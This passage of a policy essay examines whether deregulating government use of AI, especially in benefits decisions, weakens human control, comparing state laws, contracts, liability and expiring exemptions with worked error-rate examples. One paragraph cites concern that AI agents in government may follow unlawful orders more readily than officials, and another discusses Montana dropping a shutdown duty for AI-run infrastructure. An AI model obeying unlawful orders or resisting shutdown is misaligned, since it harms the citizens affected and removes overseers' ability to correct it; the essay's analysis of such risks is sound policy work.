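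Claimants also have to know what to challenge. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". If a government repeals the duty to tell a seasonal worker that a model flagged her claim, she can still appeal. But she will probably argue only about her own payslips, and her appeal will do little for others with the same problem.

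The third premise is therefore too simple. Deregulation leaves many duties in place, but those duties may depend on information that only the repealed rules required.

### The wider case for and against deregulation

Ball opposes "literally almost all AI regulation". In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he calls the state a "tragic necessity" and expects existing law and private initiative to resolve most everyday problems with AI. He often finds existing law confusing or outdated, however, and would like to cut it back too. Elsewhere he accepts that a hands-off approach is unlikely to work for models like Mythos, but he rejects a licensing agency because he thinks no single body could understand such a wide range of risks and licensing would give it too much power over a basic technology.

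Some rules on AI increase the power of the state or of companies over individuals. The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to freeze every account until the user proved their age. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) reports a warning from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that companies could then link every chatbot conversation to a verified identity. Someone who wants citizens to control the state has a good reason to oppose such a rule.

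Many advocates of lighter regulation also want firm limits on government. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens free expression. Londono's concern is with companies, but anyone who distrusts state power should also worry about an agency that uses AI to stop benefit payments or choose whom to investigate. A consistent libertarian could therefore support deregulating the market while tightening the rules on the government's own use of AI.

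Governments often defend deregulation on more practical grounds, arguing that legal uncertainty stops organisations from adopting useful systems. The ICO cites a survey in which 34% of larger British firms named regulatory compliance as a top barrier to adoption. Another survey found that 37% of business leaders had no plans to integrate AI, largely because the rules were unclear. Claimants gain nothing if an agency can't tell whether a better system is legal and so keeps a slow manual process that makes 8,000 errors.

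But uncertainty is a reason for clearer rules, not necessarily looser ones. The ICO says Britain's 2025 reform, which loosened the rules, made it more important to clarify what counts as a solely automated decision. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Commons committee argues that effective safeguards would give businesses, especially small ones, more confidence to adopt AI. Neither survey asked public agencies, which may worry less about fines and more about a court striking down a whole programme.

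Supporters of binding law think that governments usually act too late. The Los Angeles Times article *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) gives the example of black lung, which doctors identified in miners in the mid-19th century, although federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969. The article's examples are somewhat selective, because they leave out feared technologies that turned out to be harmless. The article also objects to letting AI companies decide which harms are acceptable. It quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits.

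The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants the duty to prevent harm to fall on whoever is best able to prevent it. It found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and know less about the risks. Mondaq reports that the committee's proposed Bill would set stricter requirements for riskier systems and avoid unjustified burdens on small businesses. A benefits agency could gain from such a law even if it imposed no new duty on the agency, because the agency's supplier would have to find and disclose more of the model's faults.

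### Which humans are meant to control the system

People who agree that humans should control AI may disagree about which humans. At the end of November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans must always retain control over AI and that elected governments must shape its future, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He was talking mainly about the most advanced models, which might one day improve themselves. But his government had just declined to commit to the AI Bill, under which people would have been told when AI affected decisions about them.

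Some people think that cutting rules restores elected control, because voters can remove a minister but not a civil servant, and each procedure that regulators or courts impose gives unelected people a chance to delay what voters chose. President Trump appealed to a similar idea in a February 2025 deregulation order, which he presented as restoring the constitutional separation of powers. The argument has some force, since a minister who wins an election on a promise to simplify benefits shouldn't have to wait years for officials to finish impact assessments.

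However, a minister's control over an agency is different from citizens' control over the minister. Suppose a minister tells the agency to adjust its model to refuse another 5,000 claims a year. The order gives her more control over the agency, but if nobody has to publish the change, voters can't judge it and the people refused can't easily challenge it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that governments can hide political decisions in such technical choices. He says even "weak" democratic control requires that the state's use of AI be transparent, that it follow laws voters can influence through fair elections, and that an authority independent of the executive supervise it.

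The last requirement looks undemocratic to anyone who thinks only elected people should have power. Bogiatzis-Gibbons answers a similar objection to citizens' assemblies by pointing out that a statute can create them and limit their time and purpose. A statute could give an independent supervisor a similar mandate, which parliament could change. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* avoids the objection by proposing to give the power to elected legislators. Congress would ban AI in certain sensitive areas of government unless it approved a detailed plan from the president.

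A government with few AI statutes can still have a lot of control over AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Voters had little chance to see how the president used his control in this case. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites two legal scholars who consider this "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes.

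Officials can also protect citizens from an elected government. *Law-Following AI* warns that AI agents in government may be much more willing than human employees to follow unlawful orders, unless developers design them to obey the law. Robodebt shows that human officials don't always refuse either. But an official can at least resign, complain to an ombudsman or testify at an inquiry, so replacing officials with AI agents could give a minister more control while removing people who might have exposed an abuse.

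Suppliers have the weakest claim to control, because the public can't vote them out, but they may still enforce limits that an elected government once accepted. In Mounk's interview *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, from the early days of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, Ball says that the Biden administration agreed to the company's limits in June 2024 and that the Trump administration kept nearly the same terms when it expanded the contract a year later. On his account, Anthropic was defending an agreement it had made with two administrations, and the Pentagon had changed its mind.

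The table shows who would probably gain and lose control under five different measures, only some of which are deregulatory.

| Measure | Gains control | Loses control |
|---|---|---|
| Agency need not tell claimants about its model | Ministers and managers | Claimants, and voters who learn of faults through complaints |
| Agency need not have every claim signed | Managers | Hardly anyone, if the official had no time to review |
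| Supplier may not restrict lawful uses | Elected government | Supplier, and anyone its limits protected |
| Agents replace officials | Ministers | Officials who might refuse an unlawful order, and the public |
| Chatbot users must prove their age | Parents and regulators | Users who want to remain anonymous |

### The claim that survives

Deregulation reduces people's control over a government's AI if it removes an enforceable duty that gave someone information about a system, or the time or power to correct it, and neither another law nor the agency provides the same thing. Not all deregulation reduces human control, since ending a worthless review can improve decisions and some new rules give the state more power over citizens.

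By this standard, the American decision to stop requiring notice probably reduced claimants' control, since agencies have little reason to give notice voluntarily. Britain's reform is harder to judge. It removed a ban that agencies could often avoid and kept the right to human intervention, but it also lets a minister redefine meaningful involvement. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* warned that the government might use this power to waive restrictions where a human can't practicably influence the technology. This would remove safeguards from the systems that officials are least able to correct.

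The European delay also reduces human control if agencies use the extra 16 months to put off training their overseers. If an agency trains them anyway, the delay doesn't reduce control there, but the people it makes decisions about can't yet rely on the AI Act to require that training.

The evidence for the narrower claim is mostly indirect. Nobody has compared similar agencies with and without a particular duty and counted how many wrong decisions each corrected. Even with a careful before-and-after study of American agencies, researchers would struggle to separate the effect of the new memo from the effects of weak enforcement and staff cuts.

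## Ways to keep human control with fewer rules

A government that drops a rule can keep human control over AI if something else gives people the same information, time and power. The substitute might be a stricter rule for the government alone, a test of results, a contract, a lawsuit or an expiry date.

### Binding the state and leaving the market freer

Many American states regulate their own use of AI but impose few duties on private firms. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) found that about 9% of the state AI bills it tracked in 2025 became law, and that most of those laws concerned government use or state investment rather than direct duties on industry. According to AEI's *More than 1000 AI Bills Later*, a fifth of that year's AI bills dealt with how agencies buy, use and oversee AI. Most of these states have no general law on risky private systems like the one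 Colorado passed in 2024 and later replaced.

The table shows what five states require of human reviewers in government. The dates come mainly from WashU Law's *Government Use of AI*.

| State | Human review | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | People must be able to review a system's inputs and outputs, and to disable it | In force since September 2025; detailed rules adopted in February 2026 |
| Montana | A trained official must review every recommendation or decision that could affect someone's rights or duties | In force since October 2025 |
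| Kentucky | Review depends on the use and the risk, and agencies must disclose how much there was | Passed in 2025; regulations due by December 2025 |
| Maryland | Works mainly through inventories and assessments of systems | In force since July 2024 |
| New York | The original law barred automated benefits decisions without human oversight | Signed in December 2024; a 2025 amendment appears to have narrowed it |

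The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* applies its strictest duties to systems meant to be a "controlling factor" in a decision about access to a government service. The definition includes any system that can alter the outcome, so a benefits agency couldn't escape these duties by having an official approve each of its model's recommendations. It might still try to claim that the model only performs a "preparatory task", which the law exempts. The agency would have to put a standard notice on its application forms and websites, which would tell a claimant that it uses a model but not that the model had recommended refusing her claim.

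Texas adopted an ethics code for state and local bodies. *TAC219 General Information*, a summary by the University of Texas at El Paso, explains that humans must be able to disable systems that produce harmful or inaccurate results. EdTX's *Texas K-12 AI Compliance Guide* (2026), written for school districts, calls this a "kill-switch mandate". An agency may be able to disable a system but lack the staff to do so.

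Texas relies mostly on state officials to oversee its agencies' use of AI. Agencies report to the state's Department of Information Resources, which added questions on AI to its 2026 review of agencies' technology, according to Government Technology (2026). People can complain on the attorney general's website, and the attorney general may ask a court to stop a violation. But the impact assessments are confidential, so a claimant can't use one to show what the agency knew about its model.

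The rules for private firms are much lighter. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), a firm may not deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but unequal effects alone don't prove intent. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the firm 60 days to fix the problem. The same chapter bans some kinds of social scoring by government. It also overrides any city or county rule on the use of AI, which could weaken control over government itself. For example, a Texas city might be unable to require its council to approve police surveillance software in advance, the way Cambridge, Massachusetts, does.

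Montana has the firmest rule on individual decisions. *HB 178* (2025) requires the reviewer to have reasonable training in the uses and limits of AI, and to be able to reject or change the output. The claimant doesn't have to complain first to get a review, and the agency can't avoid the duty by calling its model "decision support". But the law sets no minimum review time and no penalty, and it doesn't require the agency to record reviews or measure whether they catch errors. Under this law, the benefits official in the earlier example would have to review all 100,000 marks, which raised errors from 5,000 to 5,850.

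Training may not solve this. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports research in which people who got direct answers from a system relied on it more over time. When it later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

Kentucky's *SB 4* is more flexible, because an agency could concentrate its reviewers on doubtful or risky cases. Agencies must disclose when AI informs a decision, even if a person makes it, and must offer an appeal when AI contributes to a consequential decision. Claimants therefore get notice whether or not a person's involvement was "meaningful", which is the test for notice in Britain. The state's technology office must also document how much human oversight a system needs.

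Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes how Maryland's law requires agencies to list and assess their systems. It is unclear whether New York's original protection for benefits claimants survives. The state's LOADinG Act was the most direct about benefits, but the 2025 amendment focuses on automated employment decisions.

An agency under any of these laws may still be unable to learn enough about what it buys, because the state requires so little of suppliers. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that rules on government use can affect suppliers indirectly, through agencies' purchasing standards. Such rules can also influence firms that sell nothing to the state. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Commissioner's Bulletin B-0003-26* (2026) recommends that insurers review the ethics code written for state agencies, though insurers can easily ignore a recommendation.

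### What Montana's Right to Compute Act requires

The Montana Legislature also passed *SB 212* (2025), the Right to Compute Act, which protects people's right to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. Government restrictions on this right must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

The Act also has a clause on AI that controls critical infrastructure. The law that the governor signed in April 2025 doesn't require the ability to shut the AI down, though the version first introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), did. Montana Free Press' *Senate Bill 212* (2025), an entry in a tracker of the state's bills, still describes the measure as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

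| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The organisation must be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time | No duty |
| Plan | A way to keep running the facility without the AI | A "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised framework |
| Timing | Test the plan, and review it every year | Write the policy after deploying the system |
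| Systems covered | Any AI that controls the facility | Only AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one |

MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that an amendment removed the shutdown requirement. A plan prepared under federal requirements now satisfies the clause, and the Act sets no penalty for having no plan. The Act lists "ISO/IEC 4200" among its frameworks, presumably a typo for 42001, the standard used in Kentucky's law.

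The Act doesn't define "consequential decision" either. Texas and Kentucky use the phrase for decisions about things such as access to services. If a Montana court read it the same way, the clause might not cover software that opens the gates of a dam, because opening a gate doesn't decide anyone's access to services.

A power company can thus comply by writing a document once the system is running, without ever checking whether its staff could take over from it. The legislature removed the part of the clause that would have kept people in control and left the requirement to write the document.

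A shutdown duty may now be harder to introduce. The original bill listed the ability to return a facility to human control as an example of a compelling government interest, whereas the final Act lists writing a policy. The list is not exhaustive, and a later legislature could amend the Act. But a city or a state regulator that wanted a shutdown rule would have to be ready to defend it under the strict test.

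Montana can still restrict its own agencies, because the Act protects only private computing. Daniel Zolnikov, who introduced the Act, also co-sponsored the law on government use. That law was signed three weeks later, according to Montana Free Press' *House Bill 178* (2025).

### Requiring results instead of procedures

A legislature could require the benefits agency to show that its reviews correct more errors than they introduce, instead of requiring it to review every decision. An article on Mondaq distinguishes between what a policy promises, the mechanism for carrying it out, and the evidence that the mechanism worked. Montana's law on government use of AI describes the promise and part of the mechanism. A rule about results would require the evidence and let the agency choose the mechanism.

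Suppose the model gives a certainty score with each mark, and the agency sends the official only the 10,000 least certain claims. The model marks 70% of these correctly, so they contain 3,000 of its 5,000 errors. As before, the official corrects 40% of the wrong marks and overturns 3% of the right ones. This removes 1,200 errors and adds 210, so the total falls to 4,010.

| Claims | Wrong marks | Errors she would remove | Errors she would add | Net change |
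|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 least certain | 3,000 | 1,200 | 210 | −990 |
| Other 90,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 2,640 | +1,840 |
| All 100,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 2,850 | +850 |

Reviewing every claim did harm because the model is right about nearly 98% of the other 90,000 claims. The official isn't accurate enough to improve on that, according to the error inequality.

The example assumes that the certainty scores identify the doubtful claims. If the scores were worthless, the 10,000 claims would contain only 500 errors, and the official would correct 200 of them and add 285 new ones. It also assumes that she does as well on doubtful claims as on ordinary ones. She would probably find them harder, although she would have almost ten minutes for each instead of one. If she still corrected 40% of the wrong marks, her review would help until she overturned more than 17% of the right ones. The example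 has only two possible decisions and treats wrong refusals and wrong payments as equally bad.

Selective review misses all 2,000 errors that the model makes with confidence, and these could include the 1,000 wrong marks on seasonal workers' claims. The agency therefore also needs to check a random sample, as German tax offices do, but the official has no time left for this. A second official could audit a random 2,000 of the 90,000 claims that selective review skips. If all the seasonal workers' claims were among those 90,000, the audit would find about 44 wrong marks, half of them on seasonal workers' claims.

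Testing this kind of review takes less work than testing a review of every claim. An outside auditor could establish the right answers for 500 of the claims the official had reviewed. About 150 of them would have wrong marks. The official would have corrected 60 of these and wrongly overturned about ten correct marks, a difference too large to put down to luck. At fifty minutes a claim, the test would take one person a quarter of a working year, while the test across all claims would take two people a full year.

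Between audits, the auditor could mix in seeded cases, which are test claims with marks known to be wrong. Spatola wants governments to check whether people can still detect a model's failures after repeated exposure to it, so the seeding should continue long after training ends.

The agency's managers shouldn't choose the seeded cases, because they could pick easy ones. They could also meet a target for total errors while wrong refusals rose for one group of claimants, so the auditor has to report each kind of error separately and look at particular groups. A results rule doesn't suit decisions with no agreed right answer, such as whether someone had good reason to leave her job, and a proper hearing would protect that claimant better than measuring error rates.

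### Who loses when the sign-off goes

If the agency had been reviewing every claim, switching to selective review would cut its errors by 1,840. The official would no longer overturn 2,640 correct marks, though the people who benefit would never know it. She would also stop correcting 800 wrong marks among the confident claims, and those errors would stand unless a claimant appealed or an audit found them.

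This is a good reason to end the sign-off, but not the notice, the written reasons or the appeal. The 800 need these more than before, because no official will look at their claims by default. The agency still needs records of what the model did and, as in Finland, someone who is accountable for the process.

A legislature can easily repeal these protections by accident if it wrote them into the same section as the duty to sign. Whoever drafts the repeal should check what would happen to a wrongly refused claimant under the new process. If she couldn't find out why the agency refused her, or if nobody had the power to correct the decision, the repeal would remove accountability along with the useless review.

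### Putting control into the contract

The government can drop general duties on developers and instead bargain for what it needs as a customer. In April 2025, OMB issued a memo on buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), alongside its memo on agencies' use of AI. M-25-22 covers contracts from solicitations issued since autumn 2025, but not national security systems. It places no duties on companies that don't sell to the government.

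M-25-22 tells agencies to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. Contracts should let the agency monitor a system's performance and move its data and models to another supplier. For high-impact uses, contracts should also help the agency carry out the minimum practices in the other memo. M-25-22 is most specific about data and avoiding dependence on one supplier. It leaves agencies to settle much of the detail on logs, overrides and suspension. The table shows what the benefits agency would want.

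| Term | What the agency could do with it | How a badly written version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Find out which version of the model marked a claim, and from what data | The supplier deletes the logs after 30 days |
| Test access | Run seeded cases, or change one fact in a file and see whether the mark changes | The agency may not share the results with an auditor |
| Override | Change a mark permanently | The next update restores the old mark |
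| Suspension | Stop using the model at once and stop paying for it | The supplier gets months of notice |
| Exit | Take its records to another supplier | Only the first supplier's software can read them |

An agency needs the right to stop using an AI system long before it can end the contract. In Texas, a supplier that breaks the law on government AI gets 30 days to respond to the attorney general's notice, and another 30 after the agency gives notice that it intends to void the contract. In those two months, the benefits agency's model would mark about 16,000 claims, some 800 of them wrongly.

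Together, public bodies are a large customer for AI. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign group Open Rights Group, counts more than 1,500 British public contracts for AI, worth a reported £3.35 billion. A single town council has much less bargaining power, so a central government could write standard terms for every public body to use.

Usually only the agency can enforce the contract. It may never ask for the logs, either because it is short of staff, as the IRS procurement office was, or because it would prefer not to know what they show. A claimant isn't a party to the contract and would struggle to make the agency use its rights. Clauses that bind the supplier also don't stop the agency from using an accurate model for a bad purpose. Publishing the terms and the test results would at least let outsiders see which rights the agency had and whether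 it used them.

### Liability instead of prior approval

Another way to regulate less is to let an agency launch a system without anyone's approval and make the agency pay for any harm the system causes. The agency would save the months an assessment takes, and courts would check the system afterwards.

Relying on lawsuits works badly when few people sue. Suppose the benefits agency wrongly refuses 3,000 people £2,000 each and keeps £6 million that it owes. If one in ten of them sues and wins back their money, the agency repays £600,000. To take away the whole gain, courts would have to award each winner ten times what they lost. Even then, the money would come from the public budget, so the manager who chose the model might not care much.

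Putting the burden of proof on the agency would help more people win. The law could presume that an automated refusal was wrong unless the agency produced the records of the claim and recent test results for the model. An agency that kept good records could do this easily. The Amsterdam court did something similar when it expected Uber to prove that its staff had really been involved.

Texas does the opposite for firms accused under its new chapter, presuming that they used reasonable care. The people affected can't sue under the chapter. A better provision in the same law protects a firm from liability for a violation it discovers through its own testing, which gives it a reason to look for faults. Montana's Right to Compute Act requires government to justify restricting computing, but not to justify a decision that a computer made about a citizen.

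Suppliers could also be liable. A 2024 EU directive on defective products covers software, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. A court can presume that a product was defective if the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence. But the directive provides compensation only for injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a claimant who lost a benefit payment would also need to show a harm that it covers, such as medically recognised harm to her mental health.

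Lawsuits are also slow, and a court may award damages only years after a family has lost its home. An agency that fears being sued may also look for a junior official to blame. Liability is therefore a poor substitute for approval where the harm is hard to undo. It is more reasonable for small errors that the agency can quickly repay.

### Exemptions that expire

A government can keep a rule but exempt certain systems from it for a limited time, and publish each exemption with its reasons. Each exemption would end unless someone decided to renew it.

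The Texas law on government use creates a "sandbox" in which agencies and suppliers can test AI before deployment without following all the usual rules. The supplier must first submit a risk assessment and a plan for dealing with any harm found in testing. Participants report every quarter to the Department of Information Resources, which had to send the legislature its first summary by 30 November 2026. The law describes the testing as temporary but sets no time limit.

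Kentucky has a better model for the record. Its technology office must give the legislature a yearly list of the applications it received to use AI, with its decision on each and the reasons. A similar list would work for waivers. A journalist could then ask why one department needed five waivers when the others needed none.

Unlike OMB's open-ended exemption for pilots, an exemption at the benefits agency might end after 10,000 claims or twelve months, whichever came first. The ordinary rule would then apply again unless a named official renewed the exemption and published the test results.

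Mackenzie-Gray Scott also proposes that permission to use any system that poses a high risk to human rights should expire. Each permission would cover only stated uses, so an agency that bought a model to check earnings would need new permission before using it to predict fraud.

Expiry dates fail if renewal becomes automatic. An agency that has dismissed the people who used to decide claims can tell the minister that payments will stop unless the exemption continues, and the minister will probably renew it. The agency should therefore have to keep a workable alternative to the AI system for as long as the exemption lasts.

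A legislature could use expiry dates to test whether a rule is worth having. It might suspend the rule for two years in half of an agency's offices, chosen at random, and keep it in the rest. An auditor could then compare how many errors each group made and corrected.

### How the designs compare

The designs can be combined, and most of them would be weak alone.

| Design | Cost | Who can enforce it | People who never complain |
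|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for the state only | Moderate, mostly staff time | Usually another part of the same government | Protected if the review is automatic and actually works |
| Required results | High at first, because someone must establish the right answers | An outside auditor, if it can also order changes | Well protected, because a random sample includes them |
| Purchasing terms | Low to write, higher to manage | The agency | Protected only if the agency uses its rights |
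| Liability | Low until somebody sues | Anyone who can afford a case | Hardly protected |
| Expiry dates and records | Low | Whoever must approve the renewal | Protected if renewal depends on test results |

Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues that individuals shouldn't have to recognise and challenge bad systems themselves. This is a strong reason not to rely on liability in benefits decisions, since many claimants don't know that a model affected them. Setting required results works best for these decisions, but it may cost more than a small agency can afford, and the auditor needs to be independent of the minister who wants the savings.

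Even after a good audit shows that the model misreads irregular earnings, the agency can fix the model for next year without paying the people it wrongly refused this year. The law should therefore require the agency to reopen cases the error may have affected, without waiting for complaints. Reviewing the claims of the 950 seasonal workers who never appealed would take one official about half a year, at fifty minutes per claim.
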